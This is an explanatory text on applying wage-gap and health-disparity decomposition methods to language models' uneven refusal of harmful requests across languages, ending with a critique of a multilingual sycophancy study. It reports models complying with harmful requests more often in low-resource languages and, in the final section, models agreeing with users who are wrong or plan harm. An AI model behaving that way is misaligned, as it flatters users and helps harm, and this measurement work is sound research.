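### Yes-or-no outcomes

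A straight line is also awkward when the outcome is yes or no, because it can predict that a model refuses 108% of requests. The usual replacement is a curve that stays between 0 and 100%, such as the logistic curve.

With a curve, the prediction for the average member of a group is not the average of the predictions for its members, so the shortcut through group averages no longer works. The researcher has to predict the outcome for every member and then take the mean. Write P(B, A) for the mean prediction when B's members keep their own characteristics but get A's returns. The formula becomes:

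gap = [P(A, A) − P(B, A)] + [P(B, A) − P(B, B)]

The first bracket is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part. *Black Lives Matter*, a study of racial inequalities in oral cancer screening, uses this version to compare Black people with everyone else.

With a logistic model, the order in which characteristics are changed matters again, even if the model has no interactions. On a logistic curve, a change that raises a refusal rate from 50% to 73% raises a rate of 95% only to 98%. How much a characteristic seems to contribute therefore depends on which others have already changed. Kitagawa's method avoids the curve by sorting cases into categories and using the actual rate in each, but it needs enough cases in every category.

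### Why the unexplained part is not discrimination

The unexplained part of a wage gap may include discrimination, but it also includes the effect of everything the researcher failed to measure. Newspapers and some economists nevertheless treat it as a measure of discrimination. *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity* (2018) objects that unobserved factors related to productivity could produce the same remainder. In the example of the British and American men, Koh points out that the unexplained 81% includes any effect of age, diet and exercise, because the model contained only bacteria.

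Adding more characteristics does not necessarily help, because discrimination can shape them. Suppose a firm has only managers, who earn $40 an hour, and clerks, who earn $20. Half of group A are managers, but only a tenth of group B. Average pay is $30 in A and $22 in B, the same $8 gap as before. Within each job, the two groups earn the same, so a decomposition that includes occupation explains all $8. Yet the firm may have refused to promote anyone from B, in which case all the discrimination is in the explained part.

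Leaving occupation out also has a drawback, because the unexplained part then includes any difference in the jobs people wanted. The disagreement is partly about values. Oaxaca, in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, asks whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant. Reporting the split with and without occupation at least shows how much the result depends on that choice. If occupation accounts for a large share of the gap, Fortin and colleagues suggest investigating how men and women come to hold different jobs, which the decomposition cannot show.

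Neither part has a causal meaning by default. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) note in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* that the standard method does not explicitly deal with confounders, such as a family background that affects both schooling and pay. Health researchers have developed causal versions that do, but they need strong assumptions. Didden (2024) complains in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* that studies often don't justify these assumptions.

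### The formula for refusals

To apply all this to language models, replace the two groups of workers with two sets of languages, say European and African ones. Each language takes the place of a worker. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses in that language takes the place of the wage, and the amount of training text in the language takes the place of schooling. The return is the number of percentage points by which the refusal rate rises with a given increase in text. With T for a set's average amount of text (on a logarithmic scale), the formula is the one for wages:

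refusal gap = b(A) × [T(A) − T(B)] + {[a(A) − a(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] × T(B)}

Kitagawa's version needs no fitted line. Sort the languages into those with much text and those with little, and suppose a test gives these invented results:

| | Set A: share of languages | Set A: refusal rate | Set B: share of languages | Set B: refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much text | 80% | 95% | 30% | 85% |
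| Little text | 20% | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| All languages | 100% | 91% | 100% | 64% |

The gap is 27 points. The explained part is the difference in shares times the average of the two refusal rates, summed over the rows: 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 65 = 12.5 points. The unexplained part is the average share times the difference in refusal rates, also summed over the rows: 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 20 = 14.5 points. The explained part would be 10 points with A's rates alone and 15 with B's. So the amount of text explains between 37% and 56% of the gap, depending on which rates are used, and the data don't determine which to use.

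Languages with little text also tend to have few safety examples. The table has no column for safety examples, so the calculation counts their effect as an effect of text, and more text might not close 10 to 15 points of the gap. The other 14.5 points reflect the model's lower refusal rate in set B's languages even when the amount of text is similar. This could come from worse text, a poorer tokenizer, fewer safety examples or mistranslated requests, so it isn't a measure of neglect by the developer. Harmless requests need a separate calculation, because for them a higher refusal rate is worse.

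Fertility raises the same difficulty as occupation. If a language has high fertility because the tokenizer's developers had little text in it, adding fertility to the list of characteristics moves part of the effect of scarce text into fertility's share, so scarcity looks less important than it was. But leaving fertility out means that the effects of tokenizer faults unrelated to scarcity, such as a badly written rule for splitting words, are counted as effects of scarce text.

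The choice of the two sets also matters. High-resource and low-resource languages are defined by how much text they have, so the two groups don't overlap in amount of text, and every estimate of what text explains would require extrapolating beyond the data. European and African languages overlap at least in part, since Faroese, for instance, has less text online than Swahili. Even then, there are only a few dozen languages, whereas a wage study has thousands of workers. Testing more requests per language makes each refusal rate more precise but adds no new combinations of text, tokenizer and safety examples.

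## How do health researchers estimate what an intervention would do to a gap?

The Oaxaca-Blinder method divides up an existing gap, but a developer deciding whether to pay for safety examples in 40 more languages needs to forecast how much they would narrow the gap. Epidemiologists ask the same question about gaps in heart disease and blood pressure, and they have worked out what must be true before they can answer it with ordinary survey data. They first used mediation analysis, which is poorly suited to gaps between social groups, and later developed causal decomposition to study those gaps.

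### An outcome nobody could observe

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. If belonging to a certain group limits people's schooling, and poor schooling harms their health, then schooling is a mediator. Mediation analysis splits the total effect of the cause into an indirect part, which runs through the mediator, and a direct part, which doesn't.

Call the groups A and B, and let M(A) be the schooling a person would have as a member of A. Write Y(B, M(A)) for the average health of people who belong to B but have the schooling they would have had in A. Subtracting and adding this quantity, as in the derivation for wages, gives:

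total effect = [Y(A, M(A)) − Y(B, M(A))] + [Y(B, M(A)) − Y(B, M(B))]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect, where only the group changes, and the second is the natural indirect effect, where only the schooling changes.

The problem is the term Y(B, M(A)), which appears in both brackets. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, compare the heart health of Black women and white men in the United States, with education as the mediator. To calculate a natural indirect effect, researchers would need to know how healthy each Black woman would be if she had the education she would have had as a white man. Didden explains that even a perfect experiment could not show this, because nobody can put a person in one group and let her education develop naturally in the other. Researchers therefore have to make an assumption about how her health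 in one group relates to her education in the other. That assumption generally fails when group membership also affects something else that influences both education and health, and childhood poverty is a likely example.

Mediation analysis also needs a group label that could be changed, and it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean. Researchers can randomise the race stated on a job application, but this measures how employers react to a label, which is only a small part of how belonging to a group affects a person over a lifetime. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that some scholars reject altogether the requirement that a cause be manipulable.

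Languages raise the same difficulty. Anyone can translate a request from English into Yoruba and see how a finished model responds. But the number of safety examples Yoruba would have if it were English is undefined until someone decides whether this imaginary Yoruba also has English's speakers, websites and technology companies.

### Changing the mediator and leaving the group alone

In 2014 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a way round both problems, which Jackson and VanderWeele then extended. The researcher leaves everyone in their own group and asks how the gap would change if the disadvantaged group had the same distribution of the mediator as the advantaged group. To calculate this, the researcher assigns each member of the disadvantaged group a value drawn at random from those found in the advantaged group. Effects defined this way are called interventional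 effects. They depend on the distribution of education among white men, which a survey can measure, and not on the education a particular woman would have had if she had been a white man.

Call the high-resource languages H and the low-resource languages L. For refusals of harmful requests, the two quantities of interest are:

disparity reduction = L's refusal rate after the change − L's present refusal rate

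remaining disparity = H's present refusal rate − L's refusal rate after the change

The parts add up to the observed gap, which is still just a difference between two averages, with no claim about what caused it. Only the mediator needs a causal interpretation.

Didden reports a criticism of this solution by the biostatistician Caleb Miles, who showed that an interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even when the mediator transmits no effect for any individual. This could happen if group membership changed schooling only for some people, and schooling changed health only for others. The objection is serious if these effects are used to explain how a gap arose in individual lives, but it matters much less for estimating what a policy would do to an average.

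### A reduction of 24 points, or of 6

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 52% in low-resource ones, a gap of 38 points. Adequate safety examples exist for 90% of the high-resource languages and 30% of the low-resource ones. Among the low-resource languages, the model refuses 80% of harmful requests where such examples exist and 40% where they don't, which gives the overall rate of 52% (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40).

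If 90% of the low-resource languages had adequate examples, their refusal rate would apparently be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%. The disparity reduction would be 24 points and the remaining disparity would be 14 points. A developer with these figures would start commissioning safety examples.

But the low-resource languages that have examples may also have more text for pretraining. If text affects refusals too, it is a confounder, like family background in a study of schooling and pay. Call a language's text "ample" if it passes some modest threshold, which every high-resource language passes. Suppose text is ample in 80% of the low-resource languages with safety examples and in 20% of those without, and that the refusal rate in a low-resource language is:

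refusal rate = 30 + 10 (if it has examples) + 50 (if it has ample text)

This produces the same data as before. Languages with examples average 30 + 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 80%, and languages without them average 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 40%. The table shows what happens to 100 low-resource languages if 90% of them get examples but their text supply doesn't change.

| | Refusal rate | Languages now | Languages after the change |
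|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and ample text | 90% | 24 | 34.2 |
| Examples, scarce text | 40% | 6 | 55.8 |
| No examples, ample text | 80% | 14 | 3.8 |
| No examples, scarce text | 30% | 56 | 6.2 |
| Average refusal rate | | 52% | 58% |

The refusal rate rises by only 6 points, leaving 32 points of the 38-point gap. The first calculation gave the safety examples credit for 18 points that were due to text. Nobody could have spotted the mistake from the first figures, because they fit both explanations equally well.

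*Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) describes a related measure in which everyone gets the same value of the mediator instead of the same distribution. Here, providing examples for every low-resource language would raise the rate to 59%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

### The formula and its conditions

The calculation in the table follows a general formula. Let m stand for a value of the mediator (examples or no examples) and x for a value of the confounder (ample or scarce text). Then L's refusal rate after the change is the sum, over every combination of m and x, of:

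(L's refusal rate at m and x) × (share of H with m) × (share of L with x)

Only the middle term comes from the high-resource languages, because only the mediator changes. In the last term, the low-resource languages still have as little text as they do now.

The first term has to come from L's own data because the same improvement may help one group less than another. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research* (2020) estimated how much the heart-health gap between Black women and white men would shrink if education and experiences of discrimination were equal. The estimate was 59.4% assuming that discrimination had the same effect in every group, and 47.0% when the effect could differ.

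Identification, meaning that researchers can calculate the causal quantity from observable data, depends on three conditions. The most demanding is that there is no omitted confounder. Among low-resource languages with the same text supply, those with safety examples must not differ from those without in anything else that affects refusals. This assumption is weaker than what mediation analysis requires, because it concerns only the mediator and has to hold only within the low-resource group. It is still a strong assumption, and no test on the data can confirm it.

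Positivity requires that the necessary combinations of mediator and confounder occur in the data. The table barely meets this requirement, because about 56 languages would have examples and scarce text after the change, and the only evidence about such languages comes from the six that have both today.

The third condition, consistency, requires a given value of the mediator to have the same effect whether it arose on its own or an intervention set it. Safety examples written by native speakers over several years may work better than a batch machine-translated by a developer in a week, even if both count as "adequate". If so, the 10-point gain from the first kind is a poor estimate of the gain from the second.

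Researchers rely on these conditions in place of an experiment that has not been run. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment as a trial that enrols people from both groups and randomly assigns them to one of two arms. Nothing changes in the first arm, while in the second, members of the disadvantaged group receive mediator values drawn from the advantaged group. Comparing the gaps in the two arms would give the disparity reduction directly.

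### The same answer from a wage regression

An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can produce the same number if the relationships are linear and the regression includes the confounders. Jackson and VanderWeele proved that the disparity reduction then equals the mediator's contribution to the explained part of the gap, calculated with the disadvantaged group's regression coefficients.

In the example, the share of languages with safety examples differs by 0.6. If a regression on the low-resource languages leaves out text, the coefficient on the examples is 40 points, which gives 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. If the regression includes text, the coefficient is 10 points, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The rest of the decomposition, including whatever text "explains", counts as remaining disparity.

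Text's contribution can't be read in the same way, as the effect of equalizing text, if ample text makes safety examples more likely to exist. The regression compares languages with the same examples, so its text coefficient misses any benefit that text brings through the examples. Estimating the effect of equalizing text would require a separate regression that leaves out the examples and includes the confounders of text.

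### Test scores and the wages of Black and white men

Jackson and VanderWeele applied their method to a survey that had followed young Americans since 1979. The outcome was hourly pay in 2006 or 2007, when the men were in their early forties. Black men earned roughly a third less, a gap of 0.41 on a logarithmic scale. The economist Roland Fryer had already found that most of this gap disappeared after he controlled for scores on an armed forces test the men took in their youth. But he hadn't accounted for childhood circumstances, which could affect both test scores and pay. Jackson and VanderWeele added the mother's education, household income and poverty, and compared four hypothetical interventions.

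| What becomes equal | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

The second row shows what mediation analysis would estimate. It starts from a smaller gap because it compares only men with similar childhoods, and the intervention it models would give poor Black children scores no better than those of poor white children. Because 49% of the Black men had grown up poor, compared with 10% of the white men, much of the overall gap would remain. The last row shows the estimate from causal decomposition, which equalizes test scores across the two groups as a whole.

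The reductions can't be read as shares of the gap. Equalizing childhood circumstances alone removes 26% of it and equalizing test scores alone removes 66%, but equalizing both removes only 74%, less than their sum of 92%. Part of the benefit of a better childhood comes through better test scores, so both single-intervention figures include it.

Fryer's omission of childhood circumstances made little difference to the estimated reduction, which was 69% without them and 66% with them. In the invented example, by contrast, the omitted confounder was responsible for three-quarters of the estimate. The researchers could only find out that the omission mattered little by measuring childhood circumstances.

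The 66% estimate is imprecise, because the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10. The data are consistent with anything from no remaining gap to about four-fifths of the original one. The estimate also depends heavily on how "education" is defined. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalized years of education instead of test scores, the gap shrank by only 27%. The larger figure doesn't estimate the effect of any particular policy, because a government can't set test scores directly the way it can fund another year of school.

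### How strong would an omitted confounder have to be?

No study measures every confounder. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an omitted one would have to be to change the result. Park and colleagues give a simple formula for linear models, in which the error in the disparity reduction is the product of three numbers:

error = (difference in the mediator between the groups) × (difference in the confounder per unit of the mediator) × (effect of the confounder on the outcome)

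In the language example, the share of languages with safety examples differs by 0.6 between the groups. Among low-resource languages, 80% of those with safety examples have ample text, compared with 20% of those without, which is also a difference of 0.6. Ample text raises refusals by 50 points. The error is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 × 50 = 18 points, which is the difference between 24 and 6.

A researcher who has no data on text can instead use the formula to work out how strong a confounder would have to be to erase all 24 points. The second and third numbers would have to multiply to 40, so a confounder with a 50-point effect would have to be 80 percentage points more common in the languages with examples. Researchers still have to judge whether such a confounder exists, but the calculation gives them a specific number to debate.

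Park and colleagues did this in a study of heart health, using data from a survey of midlife in the United States. Among people of the same age and with a similar family medical history, Black women scored 0.965 points lower than white men. They estimated that giving Black women white men's distribution of education would close 37.3% of the gap. When they left out two confounders, childhood poverty and abuse, the estimate rose to 50.2%.

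Park and colleagues then considered discrimination, which their analysis had not included. If discrimination harmed heart health about as much as one extra step of education improved it among white men, it would have to be 20.8 percentage points more common among otherwise similar people with one step less education to erase the result. They thought this unlikely.

Their second test measures a confounder by the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that it accounts for in both the mediator and the outcome. A share of 10.7% would erase the result, and 6.4%, a small effect by the usual conventions, would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. The finding looks rather fragile on this scale but sturdy on the first, so both are worth reporting.

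Even a small error from an omitted confounder could overturn some estimates. Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024), in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, studied suicidal thoughts among American adolescents, which 45.1% of gay, lesbian and bisexual participants reported, compared with 20.0% of heterosexual ones. They weighted participants so that the first group's level of parental support matched the second's, and estimated that equal support would remove about 4 of the 25 points. If an omitted confounder made the weights wrong by 2%, the reduction could become statistically insignificant, and an error of up to 9% could erase it. The team concluded that better parental support would close a modest part of the gap at best.

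These calculations cover only omitted confounders. Park and colleagues acknowledge that errors in measuring the mediator need a separate analysis, which their method doesn't provide.

### What is it fair to hold equal?

Researchers have to define a gap before they can estimate how to reduce it. If one group has more heart disease only because it is older, few people would call the difference unjust, so a fair comparison adjusts for age. Adjusting for income is more questionable, for the same reason as adjusting a wage gap for occupation. Health researchers call a variable "allowable" if they consider it fair to adjust for. Deciding which variables are allowable is an ethical choice that researchers can't settle with a statistical test.

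Jackson and colleagues chose allowable variables twice, once for measuring the gap and once for designing the intervention. They studied 25,287 patients with high blood pressure in an American health system, where doctors stepped up treatment slightly less often for Black patients than for white ones. To measure the gap in blood pressure control, they held age and sex equal. To equalize treatment, they also took account of current blood pressure, diabetes and other conditions, because a doctor should treat sicker patients differently. They did not treat insurance or neighbourhood deprivation as allowable for either purpose, but still included both in the analysis as possible confounders. A variable can therefore be needed to estimate an effect even when it would be unfair to hold it equal in measuring the gap.

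Matching people on the wrong characteristics can preserve part of the disadvantage. Shen and colleagues point out that equalizing parental support only among families with the same income would leave in place any difference in support that comes from income. Didden faced a similar decision when studying the pay of 11,924 people in western Germany. When she gave women the job characteristics and work experience of men, she matched them on age and education but not on whether they had children. If she had also matched on children, mothers would have received the job characteristics and experience of fathers, and childless women those of childless men. Across the interventions she considered, the gap in log pay shrank by up to 86%.

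For language models, request content is clearly allowable, and matched requests already hold it equal. Text supply is not clearly allowable. Suppose a developer in the earlier example argued that a model can't be expected to behave safely in a language it has barely seen, and compared only languages with ample text. The refusal rate would be 90% in the high-resource languages and about 86% in the 38 remaining low-resource ones, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 4. The arithmetic would be correct, but the comparison would leave out speakers of the other 62 languages, where the model refuses only about 31% of harmful requests.

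## When can a share of a safety gap be called causal?

Suppose someone reports that scarce text accounts for 60% of a safety gap. That share is causal only if more text in the worse-served languages would have closed 60% of the gap. To judge whether it would have, we need to know which factors affect which others. Researchers usually draw these relationships as a causal diagram, with an arrow from one factor to another if changing the first would change the second.

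### From web presence to refusals

The diagram for a safety gap starts with web presence, meaning how many of a language's speakers are online and how much they write there in that language. Web presence determines how much text developers can collect. The amount of text affects the tokenizer, because languages with more text get more merges, and it affects how well the model knows the language. It also affects the supply of safety examples, because developers often make these by machine translation, which needs text to learn from. A tokenizer with high fertility limits the model's knowledge further, because less content fits into the training budget. The model's knowledge and the safety examples both influence whether the model refuses a harmful request.

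Other causal links make it harder to isolate the effect of scarce text. Web presence also affects safety examples directly, because companies hire raters where they expect customers, so it confounds comparisons of text volume with refusals. The tokenizer depends on a language's script and spelling as well as its volume of text. Scarce text also leads to poor machine translation of the test requests, which changes the measured gap without changing the model.

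Sending a finished model the same 500 requests in English and in accurate Yoruba translations is an experiment that measures the causal effect of language on that model's refusals. But the model was trained on less Yoruba text, splits Yoruba into more tokens and has had less safety training in it, so translating the requests changes all three factors at once. If the refusal rate is 30 percentage points lower in Yoruba, scarce text might account for all of that gap, part of it or none.

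### What "more text" means

A causal claim about text volume requires a definition of adding text, and the usual units give different results. The same content takes up different numbers of bytes in different languages, so equal byte counts can hold unequal amounts of content. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) calculated these differences, called byte premiums, for 1,155 languages in *A Bit of a Problem*. In later work on tokenizers, Arnett and colleagues cite a premium of 3.51 for Burmese, so a gigabyte of Burmese holds about as much content as 285 megabytes of English.

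Counting tokens is worse, because the count depends on the tokenizer, which is one of the causes under study. A bad tokenizer could make a language appear to have more text than it does. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A billion tokens of Bengali would therefore hold as much content as about 640 million tokens of English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but only about 220 million with the other two.

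Word counts aren't comparable across languages either. Arnett and colleagues give the example of a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, consider sentence counts less misleading, provided that software can find where each sentence ends.

Even with a good unit, "more text" could mean several interventions with different effects. Text added before developers train the tokenizer can improve both the tokenizer and the model's knowledge, while text added later improves only the model's knowledge. The effect also depends on the kind of text. A testable claim would specify these details, unlike "60% of the gap is due to data". One example is that the model's refusal rate on harmful Yoruba requests would have been 12 percentage points higher if its developer had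 added Yoruba conversations with as much content as ten gigabytes of English, before training the tokenizer and without removing text in other languages.

### Training that outsiders can't see

To estimate such an effect from existing models, researchers need to know how much text in the language each model was trained on and what else its developer did for that language. Developers rarely publish either. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open models on grammar in 101 languages. None of the six had public training data, so Chen and Jumelet substituted the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

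This proxy gives a language the same value for every model, although developers mix their training data very differently. TinyAya's developers emphasised low-resource languages, whereas *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual pretraining, reports that only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were in languages other than English. Chen and Jumelet warn that a language's actual share of the training text may differ substantially between model families.

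Such errors add bias as well as noise. Suppose a company with customers in Indonesia buys Indonesian text and also pays for Indonesian safety examples. The purchased text doesn't appear in Common Crawl, so a regression that adjusts for Common Crawl would attribute some of the text's effect to the safety examples.

Later stages of training are just as opaque. Chen and Jumelet tested models on grammar before and after post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences. TinyAya lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, and the largest Gemma 4 model lost 30.9%. The researchers couldn't isolate the reason because the developers had not published what they did in post-training.

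*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured how much usefulness models lose through safety training in each language, using a method that partly avoids the problem of secrecy. Because a separately trained model without safety training might have differed in other ways too, the researchers edited finished models to remove the refusals, which required no training data. The loss was consistently larger outside English. This design holds the pretraining text and the tokenizer fixed, which is a major advantage over comparing models from different companies. An edited model may still differ from one that never had safety training, and the paper names training models from scratch, with and without safety training, as the better-controlled test.

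### Combinations that don't exist

No language has as much text as English but is poorly tokenized, so nobody can observe how a model behaves in one. Developers train tokenizers on the text they have, so the language with the most text is usually tokenized best. Mandarin comes closest, since it needed many tokens even in tokenizers trained on Mandarin alone, but it has much less text on the web than English. A regression would have to extrapolate to this combination from languages that differ in both amount of text and tokenizer quality.

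An experiment can create combinations of language and text volume that the web doesn't supply. Arnett and colleagues trained single-language tokenizers for 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text and the same vocabulary sizes for each language. Researchers had previously seen unequal token counts only in multilingual tokenizers, where the languages also had unequal amounts of text, so volume could have explained the whole difference. With equal volumes, the languages still needed very different numbers of tokens for the same content. Giving extra text to languages with high byte premiums made no detectable difference. A shortage of text therefore can't be the only reason for high token counts, and this conclusion is causal because the researchers set the volumes themselves.

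Tokenization also varies across existing models. Bengali token counts differ threefold between GPT-4o and Mistral, while Bengali speakers' web presence is the same for both. But the two models differ in size, training data and safety training too, so comparing their refusals in Bengali would not isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

### Adjusting for too much

Tokenizer fertility, a model's knowledge of a language and the supply of safety examples all depend partly on text volume. The more of these a researcher controls for, the more of text volume's effect the estimate leaves out.

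Suppose ample text raises a model's refusal rate by 30 points. Of these, 10 come from a better tokenizer, 15 from better knowledge of the language that has nothing to do with the tokenizer, and 5 from a larger supply of safety examples. If these effects simply add up and there are no confounders, the regression gives the following results:

| Consequences of text held equal | Apparent effect of ample text |
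|---|---|
| None | 30 points |
| Fertility | 20 points |
| Fertility and knowledge of the language | 5 points |
| Fertility, knowledge and safety examples | 0 points |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but only the first row shows what ample text would achieve. The last row could lead someone to claim that text volume doesn't matter "after controlling for everything".

Holding fertility equal can also create a false pattern. A language may have low fertility because it has plenty of text or because a developer built a tokenizer for it. Low-fertility languages with little text are therefore mostly ones with a tokenizer built for them, and the developer probably paid for safety examples too. Scarce text could then appear harmless or even beneficial.

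By contrast, someone estimating the tokenizer's effect should hold text volume equal, because volume affects both the tokenizer and the refusals.

### Languages that affect one another

Languages in the same model share parameters, so training on one can affect how the model handles another. This breaks an assumption that wage studies can usually make, that one worker's schooling doesn't change another's pay. *ATLAS* reports 774 training experiments, with models of up to two billion parameters, that measured how much training on each of 38 languages helped or hindered the model in each of the others. How well a model handles Nepali may depend on how much Hindi it has seen, so the effect of adding Nepali text has no single value. If the total training budget is fixed, adding Nepali also means training on less of something else.

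Safety training in some languages can also improve behaviour in others, and this spillover can hide the training's effect. Suppose extra training raises refusals of harmful requests by 20 points in the languages it covers and by 16 points in the rest. If both groups started at the same refusal rate, comparing them afterwards would show a difference of only 4 points, and the training would seem to have done little. Neuwinger and colleagues found that their extra safety training helped almost as much in languages it left out. To measure the full effect, researchers need to compare models with and without the training, not languages within one model.

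Related languages don't provide independent evidence. Spanish and Portuguese share most of their grammar, their script and much of their history on the web, so finding a pattern in both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding it in one. Suppose 40 languages come from eight families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.6. A standard survey-statistics formula for effective sample size gives 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 12 independent languages, which is very few for separating seven candidate causes.

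Sorting languages into broad groups doesn't solve this. Poelman and colleagues re-examined a study by Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen that compared agglutinative languages, which build long words out of many parts, with fusional languages, which pack several meanings into one ending. On average, tokenizers cut words at the right places more often in the agglutinative group. But English, a fusional language, had the second-highest score of all 22 languages, and five fusional languages scored higher than Turkish, an agglutinative one. An average for "low-resource languages" can hide equally large differences between individual languages.

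### What predicts accuracy in 63 languages

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) made a careful attempt to divide up the differences between languages in capability, rather than safety. In *DEPART*, they tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics, in up to 63 languages. They first estimated how far a language's scores typically lay from the average for the same model and benchmark, which was 7.8 percentage points on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning.

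The team then added each language's resource class, script, family and distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The typical remaining distance was 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. The paper reports that these features explain 79% of the variance between languages on understanding (interval 57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning (interval 73% to 99%).

These percentages are reductions in variance, not the share of the gap that would disappear. Variance is the square of the typical distance, so its percentage reduction is larger. On understanding, the distance fell from 7.8 to 3.5 points, a drop of 55%. Even the 55% doesn't estimate what an intervention would do, because nobody can change a language's family or its distance from English. The resource class combines raw text with labelled data and software tools, so its coefficient could reflect any of them.

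In a larger regression, the strongest predictor was how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. To measure this similarity, the researchers ran the same professionally translated sentences through a model and compared the patterns of activity in its middle layer. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

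Similarity to English is at most a mediator, not a root cause, because the text, the tokenizer and the training method produce it, and it exists only once the model has been trained. Adding similarity and the other model-specific variables to the regression reduced the resource-class coefficient from 3.8 to 2.2 points on understanding and from 5.7 to 3.7 on reasoning, as we would expect if better resources worked partly through similarity.

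The same fall would occur if similarity had no effect of its own on accuracy. Better resources might improve the model's knowledge of a language, and that knowledge might raise both similarity and accuracy. Forcing the model to represent Yoruba more like English would then not improve its answers. A causal role for similarity is even more doubtful for safety, because models can represent harmful and harmless requests differently and still fail to refuse the harmful ones.

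Uppadhyay and colleagues call all their coefficients correlational and say that causal claims would need controlled training experiments, which they did not run. But in the abstract they promise levers for the "root drivers" of disparity, and they attribute differences of about 5 points, specific to one model and one language, "almost certainly" to undisclosed choices of pretraining data. That may be a good guess, but it treats an unexplained remainder as a measure of one unobserved cause, as newspapers do when they attribute the unexplained part of a wage gap to discrimination.

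The team was more cautious about a third set of tests, on translation and summarisation in 12 South Asian languages, and did not report a share for them. Nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language. Only Tamil used the Tamil script, for example, so no regression can distinguish the effect of the script from the effect of the language. Adding the features made the estimated spread between languages 22 times larger instead of smaller.

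The 79% and 92% shouldn't be applied to refusals. On the capability tests, the seven models' scores put the languages in much the same order, with a median agreement of about 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. Refusals don't follow one common order. In the 60-language safety test by Neuwinger and colleagues, translation made Olmo comply with more harmful requests and Llama with fewer, so a language's features alone can't explain the direction of its gap.

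### "Causal evidence" from 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* studies a behaviour closer to safety: sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan to do harm. The researchers gave six models statements on 33 topics, from diet to tax evasion, in 38 languages. For each statement, they wrote one answer that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, then recorded to which answer each model assigned the higher probability.

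The study sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five "zero-shot" languages (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia), which are almost absent from the data used to train assistants. The last two columns of the table give R-squared, the share of the variation between languages that a regression accounts for. The first regression uses only the resource tier, and the second adds language family and script.

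| Model | Sycophancy: high-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | R-squared: tier only | With family and script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 0.48 | 0.75 |
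| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 0.72 | 0.91 |

According to the paper, the rise in R-squared confirms that structural properties of languages mediate sycophancy. But the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, 13 of which occur only once. If every family and script has its own coefficient, as the paper's formula implies, the Khmer script's coefficient can take whatever value makes the prediction for Khmer exactly right, and the same is true of the other 12 scripts that occur once. Six more languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, also get an exact fit because no other language has the same combination of family and script. In total, 19 of the 38 languages would fit perfectly whatever their scores were.

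Random labels would have raised R-squared about as much as language family and script did. Family and script add 23 independent coefficients to a regression that has 36 degrees of freedom left after fitting the tiers, so random labels in the same pattern would on average account for 23/36, or 64%, of the variation that the tiers leave unexplained. The real families and scripts accounted for 42% to 67% of it, depending on the model.

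The larger regression also provides very little evidence about the effect of resources. All nine Indo-European languages in Latin script are high-resource, and all three languages in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, are low-resource. Among languages with the same family and script, resource tiers differ in only two comparisons: Indonesian against Malay and Tagalog, and Assamese against Bengali.

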